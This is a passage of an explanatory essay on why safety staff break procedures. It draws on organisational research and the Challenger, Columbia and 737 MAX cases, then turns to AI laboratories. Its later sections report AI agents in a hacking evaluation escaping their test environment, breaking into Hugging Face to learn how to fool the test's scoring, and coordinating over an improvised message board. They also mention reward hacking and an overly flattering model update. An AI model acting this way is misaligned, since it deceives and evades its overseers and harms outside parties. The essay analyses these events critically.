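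Before they started, the students with goals answered questions about how committed they were to reaching them. The more committed students made more words but were no more likely to lie. This counts against the idea that devotion to a goal leads people to cheat for it, but only slightly, because nobody cares about a word puzzle as they might care about protecting the world.

### Breaking rules for a company one believes in

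Researchers call misconduct meant to help an employer "unethical pro-organizational behavior". Examples include lying to customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents. Cutting a safety test short so that the company can launch on time would count too.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, tested in two field studies whether employees who identify strongly with their employer do more unethical things for it. People who identify with a company feel that its successes and failures are partly their own. The team surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously, according to *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, a BYU News article from the university where Bingham taught. The researchers had expected that, for example, a community activist working for a manufacturer with admired social programmes might be more willing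 to cut corners for it.

Umphress and colleagues were surprised to find that employees who identified with their company were more likely to break rules for it only if they also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that people should repay good treatment. They suggest that such employees may also expect the company to reward them later, which would make their motive partly self-interested.

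*Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2024) later pooled 31 samples from such surveys, covering 8,861 people. It found a correlation of 0.19 between identifying with an employer and misbehaving on its behalf, so the two share under 4 per cent of their variation. The link appears to be real, but you can predict very little about whether someone will break a rule from how loyal they feel.

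Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, asked whether people who act unethically on their organization's behalf are mainly trying to help others or themselves. This behavior had an average correlation of 0.09 with traits and attitudes that involve helping people, and 0.33 with self-interested ones. Seven of the eight predictions based on self-interest held up, compared with two of the eight based on helping others.

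This is a reason to be cautious about the explanation "I did it for the company". An evaluator's signature that helps the company launch on time may also help her own career, and she may sincerely notice only the first effect. Umphress and Bingham proposed in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* that loyalty leads to misconduct through neutralisation. Neutralisation would also fit a person who wants the launch for herself and finds the company's interest the most respectable reason to give.

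Managers may matter more than loyalty does. Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, pooled studies of unethical leadership and found a moderate positive link between it and employee misconduct meant to benefit the company. The true link may be weaker, because they also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and ignore weak ones.

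Most of this research has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on surveys, and correlations don't show whether loyalty leads to misconduct or whether, for example, people grow more attached to a company after bending rules for it. The more serious weakness here is that the surveys measure loyalty to an employer, which is different from belief in a mission. The evaluator might have little affection for her company and still believe that the world is safer if a careful developer stays ahead. If a rival became the more careful developer, she would want the rival to win.

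### Does working for a good cause license misconduct?

A good cause might also lead to misconduct by making people feel they have already done their share of good. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where someone who has behaved well then behaves worse than they otherwise would. It is similar to the ledger excuse, in which people use past good conduct to excuse a present lapse.

John List and Fatemeh Momeni looked for this effect in a workplace experiment. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. The workers didn't know they were in a study. They got part of their wages in advance, so they could easily take the money and do nothing, or report readable images as unreadable. Some also learned that the employer supported charity.

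In the published paper *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni report results from more than 1,500 workers. When they introduced a charitable programme, 24 per cent more workers shirked. List and Momeni think moral licensing fits the pattern best.

Another explanation is that workers distrust their employer's motive for giving. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, an experiment on employers' donations to charity, found that people worked less hard when the donation depended on their performance than when it was unconditional. The researchers argue that workers see a conditional donation as a way to get more work out of them. The effect was strongest among workers who did not care about charity, who presumably felt little moral credit for the donation.

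In List and Momeni's experiment, workers hurt their employer by keeping money for work they hadn't done, which is nearly the opposite of breaking a rule to help the organisation succeed. Learning that a temporary employer gives to charity is also very different from joining a company because of its goals. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that staff at an admirable organisation will follow its rules more carefully.

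The wider research on moral licensing once looked solid. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means the average person in the licensed group behaved worse than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

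There were already reasons for doubt, because published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones and the studies were small, averaging about 81 people each. An experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 330 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated their results, so if mainly significant results get published, the published average will be too high.

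Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias in two ways. The first method estimates what a very large study would find, based on the tendency of smaller studies to report bigger effects. It gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts for that. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high, so there may well be a small effect, but they can't rule out that there is none.

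Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, replicated one of the founding studies of moral licensing, though with a smaller effect (Donnelly, 2024, *Moral Licensing*).

Good behaviour can also make people more consistent, because they come to see themselves as the kind of person who behaves well. Donnelly says that researchers don't understand well when good behaviour leads to consistency and when it leads to licensing, but lists some possible factors, including how much people sacrifice to do the good deed. In research by Gneezy and colleagues, good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that did led to more good behaviour. If this is right, it is reassuring about experienced safety staff. An evaluator who has held up launches and lost friends over it may be less likely to use her past good behaviour to excuse breaking a rule than a colleague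 whose only contribution so far is to have joined a company with a good mission statement.

Being watched may also matter. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a later meta-analysis, explains licensing by reputation, and it predicted in advance that the effect would be larger when people were observed. On this view, good deeds license bad ones partly by protecting people from suspicion. The evaluator's colleagues know she is strict, so if she signs a form early they may assume she had a reason, and she may count on that.

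### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that competition makes people break more rules is moderately strong. The New York study recorded illegal conduct by working inspectors on a very large scale, and the effect disappeared where customers couldn't or wouldn't switch garages. The main uncertainty is how large the effect is elsewhere. One extra garage on the street changed few results, but a single launch by a rival may put much more pressure on an AI company with only two or three competitors. Competition probably affects safety staff as well as hourly-paid inspectors, but nobody has measured by how much.

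The evidence that a mission increases rule-breaking is weak. Loyalty to an employer has a small link with misconduct on its behalf, the moral licensing effect may be close to zero, and neither is the same as believing in a cause. A better experiment would give people a safety check to complete, persuade a random half of them that finishing early would protect others, and compare how many people in each half skipped steps. None of the studies above did this. A mission could still strongly affect a few people, such as those who think a disaster will follow if their side loses, but this would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary employees.

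## How does a breach come to look normal inside an organisation?

People need an excuse for breaking a rule only while they feel they are breaking one. In her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how that feeling can fade, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. People who have departed from a standard enough times without a disaster may no longer notice that they are departing from it.

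### The damaged seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep the gas in, but engineers had known for years that the gas sometimes damaged them. Concerns about the seals went back to the late 1970s, according to the magazine Astronomy.

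A later chapter by Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how the engineers came to accept the damage. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, though NASA treated it as an operational one, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. At first, an eroded O-ring was one problem among many, so it didn't stand out as it does to anyone who knows what happened later.

The engineers couldn't monitor the seals in flight, so they waited for each shuttle to return, worked out what had caused any damage and fixed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one fix, a heat-resistant putty that acted as an extra sealant. When the next mission came back with less damage or none, the engineers concluded that they had understood the cause. When the damage was worse than they had allowed for, they blamed unusual circumstances that they thought probably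 wouldn't recur.

The damage had once been a reason to worry, but after enough flights NASA regarded it as an acceptable risk. The engineers now expected some erosion, so when they saw it again they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

Each decision to fly also became a precedent for the next. Engineers who had accepted a certain amount of erosion in front of their colleagues would have found it awkward to say that it was now too dangerous. By Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 38 per cent.

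The evaluator in the invented case could come to cut her ten-day test to four days in the same way. One year she stops on day nine because a server has failed. She records the reason, and the model does no harm. At the next launch she stops on day eight, and only has to explain why eight days is nearly as good as nine. After a few more launches she is down to four days, without ever having asked whether four are enough.

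### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was below freezing. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued in a teleconference with NASA that the cold could make the O-rings fail. Going by earlier flights, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

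*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof before the Challenger launch. Originally, engineers had to show that a flight was safe before it could go ahead. By 1986, anyone who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers couldn't, because they had too little data about the cold. Under the original standard, that lack of data would have been a reason not to launch.

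The reversal can happen through an ordinary question. Suppose the head of product asks the evaluator on day four, "Have you found anything wrong?" She hasn't, and says so. But she has not run the last six days of tests, and the company's framework requires the model to pass them.

### Why the reviews did not catch it

NASA had safety staff, and before each flight it held a four-stage review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial. The review approved the O-rings every time. Vaughan attributes this to "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is concealing it. She rejects the usual explanation, that people kept bad news from their superiors, because everyone at the agency knew about the problem.

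The senior reviewers depended on the booster engineers for information and analysis. Once those engineers had judged the seals safe to fly, each level of review built on that judgement. The safety staff couldn't effectively challenge it. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for its money and authority, had lost staff as NASA handed more oversight to contractors, and couldn't run its own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Neither was likely to hear about a problem unless the engineers had already classed it as serious.

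Similarly, if the evaluator writes "testing complete", a launch committee may approve the model because she signed, and the board may approve it because the committee did. The company then has three approvals, all based on four days of testing.

NASA also had to meet its schedules to secure yearly funding from Congress. It halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but not for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

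In 2003 much the same thing happened with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster, but this time it damaged Columbia's wing, and another seven people died. A few days later the programme manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." After Challenger, NASA had transferred some of the managers responsible for the decision, and others had retired early. It had also started tracking every anomaly and letting engineers into all the reviews. But the safety offices at its centres still got their funds from the activities they oversaw, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

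### How newcomers learn the reasons

New employees should be good at noticing a standard that has slipped, since they didn't live through the small steps. Some adopt the practice without questioning it. In Vaughan's account, others object but go along once they have heard the reasoning and learned that "this is the way we do it here".

In a 2003 paper, the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand explained how corruption becomes normal in organisations. In their account, a corrupt practice becomes part of the routine, the people involved develop justifications for it, and newcomers learn the practice and its justifications together. Some newcomers change their minds because the practice brings rewards. Others first take part in something trivial, then in something slightly worse. Ashforth and Anand also describe people who become corrupt through compromise, when they face a real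 dilemma and the practice looks like the least bad option.

The justifications in Ashforth and Anand's paper are close to those of Sykes and Matza, but newcomers learn them from colleagues. This bears on the dispute about whether people form an excuse before or after they first break a rule. A new colleague might ask the evaluator why the last six days of the test sheet are blank. If she answers that those days never turn anything up, he has an excuse before he has broken any rule. The paper is theoretical and concerns wrongdoing such as fraud, so it can't show how often this happens among safety staff.

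### Drift without a decision

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper how standards can slip even if nobody reinterprets a danger. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overload. Both tend to push the work towards the limit of safe operation. People try small variations in how they do a job and keep the ones that are quicker or cheaper. They notice costs and workload every day, but they rarely get a clear sign of how close they are to an accident, especially where there are several layers of protection, because someone who removes one layer usually sees no effect.

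In these terms, a rival's launch brings the first boundary closer. The company has less room for delay, so the evaluator feels a tighter deadline, even if nobody has suggested that she cut the test short.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 fits Rasmussen's account well. Barkett and colleagues write that the operators had got used to handling minor faults informally, without systematic reports, because they couldn't treat every one as a potential crisis. When a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, their everyday practice had moved so far from the written procedures that they struggled to recognise what was happening.

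The model's weakness is that it can explain nearly any accident afterwards. Nobody can measure in advance how close an organisation is to the third boundary, so after a disaster it is easy to say that the organisation had been drifting towards that boundary.

### The employees who certified the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It put larger engines on an old design, which changed how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. On both flights, false data from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

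The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane as safe but delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Their job was to check that designs met the FAA's requirements and to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid and supervised them. By 2019 there were about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them and Boeing's other programmes had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

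Until 2005, the FAA appointed these certifiers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check no longer existed.

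The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes four cases in which certifiers failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2013, a certifier agreed that Boeing should describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training.
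- Four certifiers knew about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In 2016, a certifier asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or got faulty sensor data, which is what later happened on both flights. They did not deal with his concerns properly, and he did not take them to the FAA.
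- Another certifier knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering planes with a sensor warning that didn't work, and told nobody at the agency.

Not all of these were breaches. The House committee says some of the conduct violated no FAA rule, and that in several cases the certifiers had no duty to pass the information on. A draft FAA review in early 2019 also concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. The non-working warning is the clearest violation, since the FAA's acting head said the approved design required the warning, but Boeing, not the certifiers, delivered the planes.

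The 2016 case may be the most instructive for safety staff. The certifier noticed the right problem but raised it only with people who worked for Boeing. He may well have felt that he had done his job, even though his role existed so that the FAA would hear about such problems.

### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its certifiers, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of more than 520 respondents, 39 per cent said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 80 per cent of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In their comments, certifiers mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about their dual role.

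If Boeing also had about 1,500 certifiers in 2016, only about a third of them answered, and people who had felt pressure may have been keener to reply. Even if nobody else had felt any, the answers would mean that about 200 certifiers had, or roughly one in seven. The figures don't show how many gave in, and some may have refused to sign.

When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 per cent, he pointed out that 97 per cent of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. That is a poor answer if more than a quarter of them feared the consequences of using it. He also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety.

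Boeing already had reason to take the survey seriously, because in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA had barred the two most senior people in the certifying unit from advocating for the company. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on certifiers.

Boeing responded to the House report by saying that change is hard but it was committed to the work, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The FAA said it welcomed the scrutiny. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with certifiers and required the FAA to approve each new certifier. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced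 the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

The pressure persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of violations. One allegation was that an employee had pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had decided that the plane did not meet the standards.

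### Did the managers know what they were risking?

Many people think the managers in these cases knew the danger and went ahead to save time or money, which researchers call the "amoral calculator" view. Vaughan held this view at first, and told Columbia Magazine that Challenger had looked like a typical case of misconduct. The commission that investigated the accident had reported schedule pressure and apparent rule violations, and it quoted the view that NASA kept taking risks "because they got away with it the last time".

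She changed her mind in the National Archives while reading an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager who had pushed for the launch. She realised that the commission had not understood NASA's technical language or how people there made decisions. She found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding to launch and had followed it consistently. In her view, the managers sincerely believed that the flight was safe because they were following rules and standards that had shifted.

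Most of the evidence fits both views.

| Evidence | If managers knowingly took the risk | If their standards had shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overruled the Thiokol engineers | They put the schedule ahead of a warning they understood | The engineers couldn't meet the standard of proof that NASA by then applied |
| NASA stopped flights for a cracked fuel duct but not for O-rings | They stopped only when the danger was too obvious to ignore | They stopped when they believed there was a danger |
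| Columbia repeated the pattern under different managers | The same pressures led new people to make the same trade | The same structure misled new people |
| Boeing avoided calling MCAS a new function | They hid a risk to save money | They thought MCAS was minor and extra training was pointless |

People who think their conduct is acceptable have less reason to hide it, so concealment helps to distinguish a breach that has come to look normal from one that people know is wrong. At NASA, the O-ring damage was common knowledge and went through formal review before every launch. This is good evidence for Vaughan's view that staff had come to see the damage as an acceptable risk before the Challenger disaster.

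Boeing's conduct is harder to explain without some calculation. The House committee's chairman said that people at a 2013 meeting had agreed never to mention MCAS outside the company, and CBS News reported that requiring simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. The committee also found that managers rejected a computer-based airspeed check because of its cost and because it might have meant simulator training. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned that exhausted employees were "deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes", and recommended stopping the line. He testified that when he told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop in such a situation, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production.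 The committee had no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash.

Even so, hiding MCAS from the FAA proves only that people at Boeing expected the regulator to ask for more work. They could still have thought the plane was safe. If they had foreseen two crashes, the launch would have looked like a terrible decision on financial grounds alone. Most plausibly, they knowingly avoided scrutiny but honestly misjudged the danger.

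The managers Vaughan studied may also have been calculating to some degree. Through motivated reasoning, the schedule could have shaped what they sincerely believed. Archives record the reasons people gave each other, but they are less useful for finding out why those reasons seemed convincing. Both views can therefore be true of the same member of safety staff. The evaluator may know that she is breaking the ten-day rule and sincerely believe that it will do no harm.

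### Are AI laboratories drifting too?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents also exist at the companies building advanced AI. They identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

They trace the production pressure to competition between a handful of companies and between the United States and China, and claim that at AI companies too, the people who argue for caution now carry the burden of proof. The support for this claim is thin, because three of the four works they cite for it were published between 2014 and 2018, before the current commercial race began, and can't document what has happened inside the companies since.

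The argument about past success is more convincing. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people may take this as proof that the model and the tests were sound, and so find it harder to justify stricter tests for the next model. But the next model is more capable, so the earlier release is weaker evidence that it is safe than one shuttle flight was for another.

For structural secrecy, they rely mainly on safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly said that products had come before safety. These accounts are valuable, but people who leave in protest are not representative of staff. On oversight, they compare AI companies with Boeing, because AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. The evaluator's position is weaker than a Boeing certifier's in one respect, because the certifier at least represented a regulator, while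 the evaluator's ten-day rule comes from her own employer, which can change it.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence. Engineers can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning sign or normal. AI companies also employ many people who think about these risks, and are more aware of them than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help much if the structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

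The most serious problem is that Barkett and colleagues study only failures. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators do that after a disaster. An organisation where people skip the same safety procedure for thirty years without an accident leaves no such record. Perhaps most organisations drift to some extent and very few have a disaster, in which case finding drift at an AI company would be weak evidence of what will happen there. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly.

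A 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues covered 33 studies of normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. It found consistent evidence of these mechanisms in every industry, so NASA was probably not a special case. However, researchers who set out to apply the concept to an industry will tend to find examples of it, so the review can't show how common the process is or how much it raises the risk of an accident.

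Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test, before a disaster happens, whether AI companies are learning or normalising deviance. Researchers could code whether each new version of a company's published safety framework made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the dates of the changes with rivals' launches and with new findings about safety. If companies are learning, the changes should follow the findings. If they are normalising deviance, the rules should get looser over time, and the changes should follow the launches. Nobody has yet published the results of such a study. It would miss drift in practice that leaves the written rules unchanged, such as when a framework still requires ten days but the evaluator and her colleagues stop after four.

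## What is known about breaches at AI laboratories?

Most of what outsiders know about safety breaches at AI companies comes from journalists' anonymous sources, the companies' own reports and former staff. Unlike a congressional committee, journalists and former staff cannot compel a company to hand over documents.

The record also contains little about people like the invented evaluator. No member of safety staff in the cases below admits to knowingly breaking a procedure and explains why. Some cases are about warnings that managers rejected, and others are about whether a company followed its own published rules. In the most bitter dispute, OpenAI accuses three of its safety staff of breaking rules, and they say they followed them.

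### Warnings before the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack. Many copies of the models worked on the test as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Without being told to, they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI didn't find out until about a week later. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 700 agents that took part. The agents seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

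No person decided on the hack, so it was not itself a breach of safety procedures, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble beforehand. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed models under test reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

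Whether this decision was a breach depends on what OpenAI's rules required after such an alert. It was a breach if the staff knew they had to halt the test, and an error if they misread the alert. If the rules left the decision to them, they followed procedure but judged badly. OpenAI has conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Staff may have come to expect this sort of behaviour, which would help explain the decision. AI models often find ways to score well without doing what the testers intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Someone who has dealt with many harmless examples may treat the next one as routine, much as NASA's engineers did with eroded O-rings. This is only a guess about the on-call staff, and METR and Redwood can't confirm it because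 OpenAI asked them to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore knows about the alerts in May and June mainly from OpenAI.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the hack, warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

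The full article, carried by the Indian outlet DT Next, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said that the company was committed to safety, took all concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development but recognised that its security practices needed to improve faster. As reported, he did not dispute that the exchange took place.

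This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint alone because the reporters saw the messages. However, they mostly paraphrase what they saw, so readers can't tell whether the executives dismissed the danger or thought the existing monitoring was good enough. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. More importantly, the reporters don't identify a written rule that the executives broke. If OpenAI's procedures did not require more monitoring, the executives overruled a warning without committing a breach. The reporters also don't say whether the two employees had formal safety jobs.

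The executives' reported reason is a plain example of production pressure. They cited the release date and, as far as the article shows, mentioned neither a rival nor a mission. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security firm, made the link with competition, saying that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He may well be right, since a release date often matters because rivals have release dates too, but the emails don't show that the executives were thinking about competition when they replied.

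The same article contains a small example of condemning the condemners. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way to break into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the weakness. OpenAI accepted the warning despite his irritation and paid Hacktron $6,500, and Stuckey later apologised.

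### Earlier warnings, and one that worked

OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date that May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If the company completed every required test, its staff worked under production pressure but did not breach safety procedures.

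In the spring of 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled some of its own expert testers when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that these testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had responded well. It withdrew the update three days later and called the launch "the wrong call".

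The facts of this case are fairly reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent them. The case also shows how staff can lose an argument without anyone threatening them or mentioning a rival. The testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, while supporters of the launch could cite users' responses. Like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers lacked the data to win the argument. Overruling them was a mistake, but it was a breach only if an OpenAI procedure gave them a veto.

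Cases like these give a lopsided picture, because warnings that managers accept seldom make the news. An exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It had already announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Both decisions followed months of public attention, so they don't show how managers respond to warnings that get little attention, but they do show that managers sometimes put such concerns ahead of a launch date.

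The record is also mostly about OpenAI. DT Next's text of the article says that OpenAI's models account for the most known incidents of this kind, about a dozen, but that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed models escaping from tests and attacking other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, blamed very bad security at OpenAI in particular, but said other companies were not much better. Reporters may also find more incidents at OpenAI because they look harder there.

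By November 2026 the concern had spread to unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

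The fear is hard to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy people, because the article draws on two dozen sources. But the article doesn't describe a specific breach, and a prediction that executives will give in to pressure is not evidence that they have.

### Did OpenAI break its own safety framework?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity risk. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to prevent behavior such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding true abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did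 not appear to have put them in place before the release.

The accusation has legal weight because a California law, SB 53, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law, which took effect in January 2026, also forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Fines could reach millions of dollars. When Nolan asked, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

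OpenAI says it complied with the law. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and it says GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

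OpenAI followed its framework only if it is right on two points. The framework must require the safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, and this model must lack that autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project finds this unconvincing because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already come top in benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

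An oversight is unlikely, because OpenAI published a clarification on the same day as the model and so must have considered the wording before the release. If it left the safeguards out, it did so on purpose, and the dispute is about whether that decision broke the rule. Of these cases, this one comes closest to safety staff approving a breach, but nothing OpenAI has said suggests that the Safety Advisory Group thought it was approving one.

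An unclear rule makes motivated reasoning easy, since someone who wants to launch only has to find a defensible reading that allows it. OpenAI's accusers have their own reasons to prefer the strict reading, since a watchdog's job is to find violations. OpenAI's staff could check themselves by asking whether they would have accepted the same reading from a rival with a High-risk model.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. That seems right whichever reading of the rule is correct, because outsiders can't tell an honest interpretation from an excuse when a company explains a rule in the same document that announces a release.

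The dispute returned after the Hugging Face hack. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the hack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The models had reportedly operated independently for days. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the hack can't show what that model could do in February. But OpenAI could hardly give the same reason for omitting the safeguards again.

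Some critics went further and argued that the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Johnston thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that it also refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the ones the agents exploited might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models qualified, and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

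Even if the models had reached Critical, OpenAI can't have deliberately ignored the threshold before it knew what they could do. It found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A deliberate breach would most plausibly have happened after that date, for example if staff kept developing the models while believing that the framework required a halt. Nolan's critics asked whether OpenAI planned to have the safeguards in place before it continued development, but they did not show that it had continued without them.

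### Safety reports that came late

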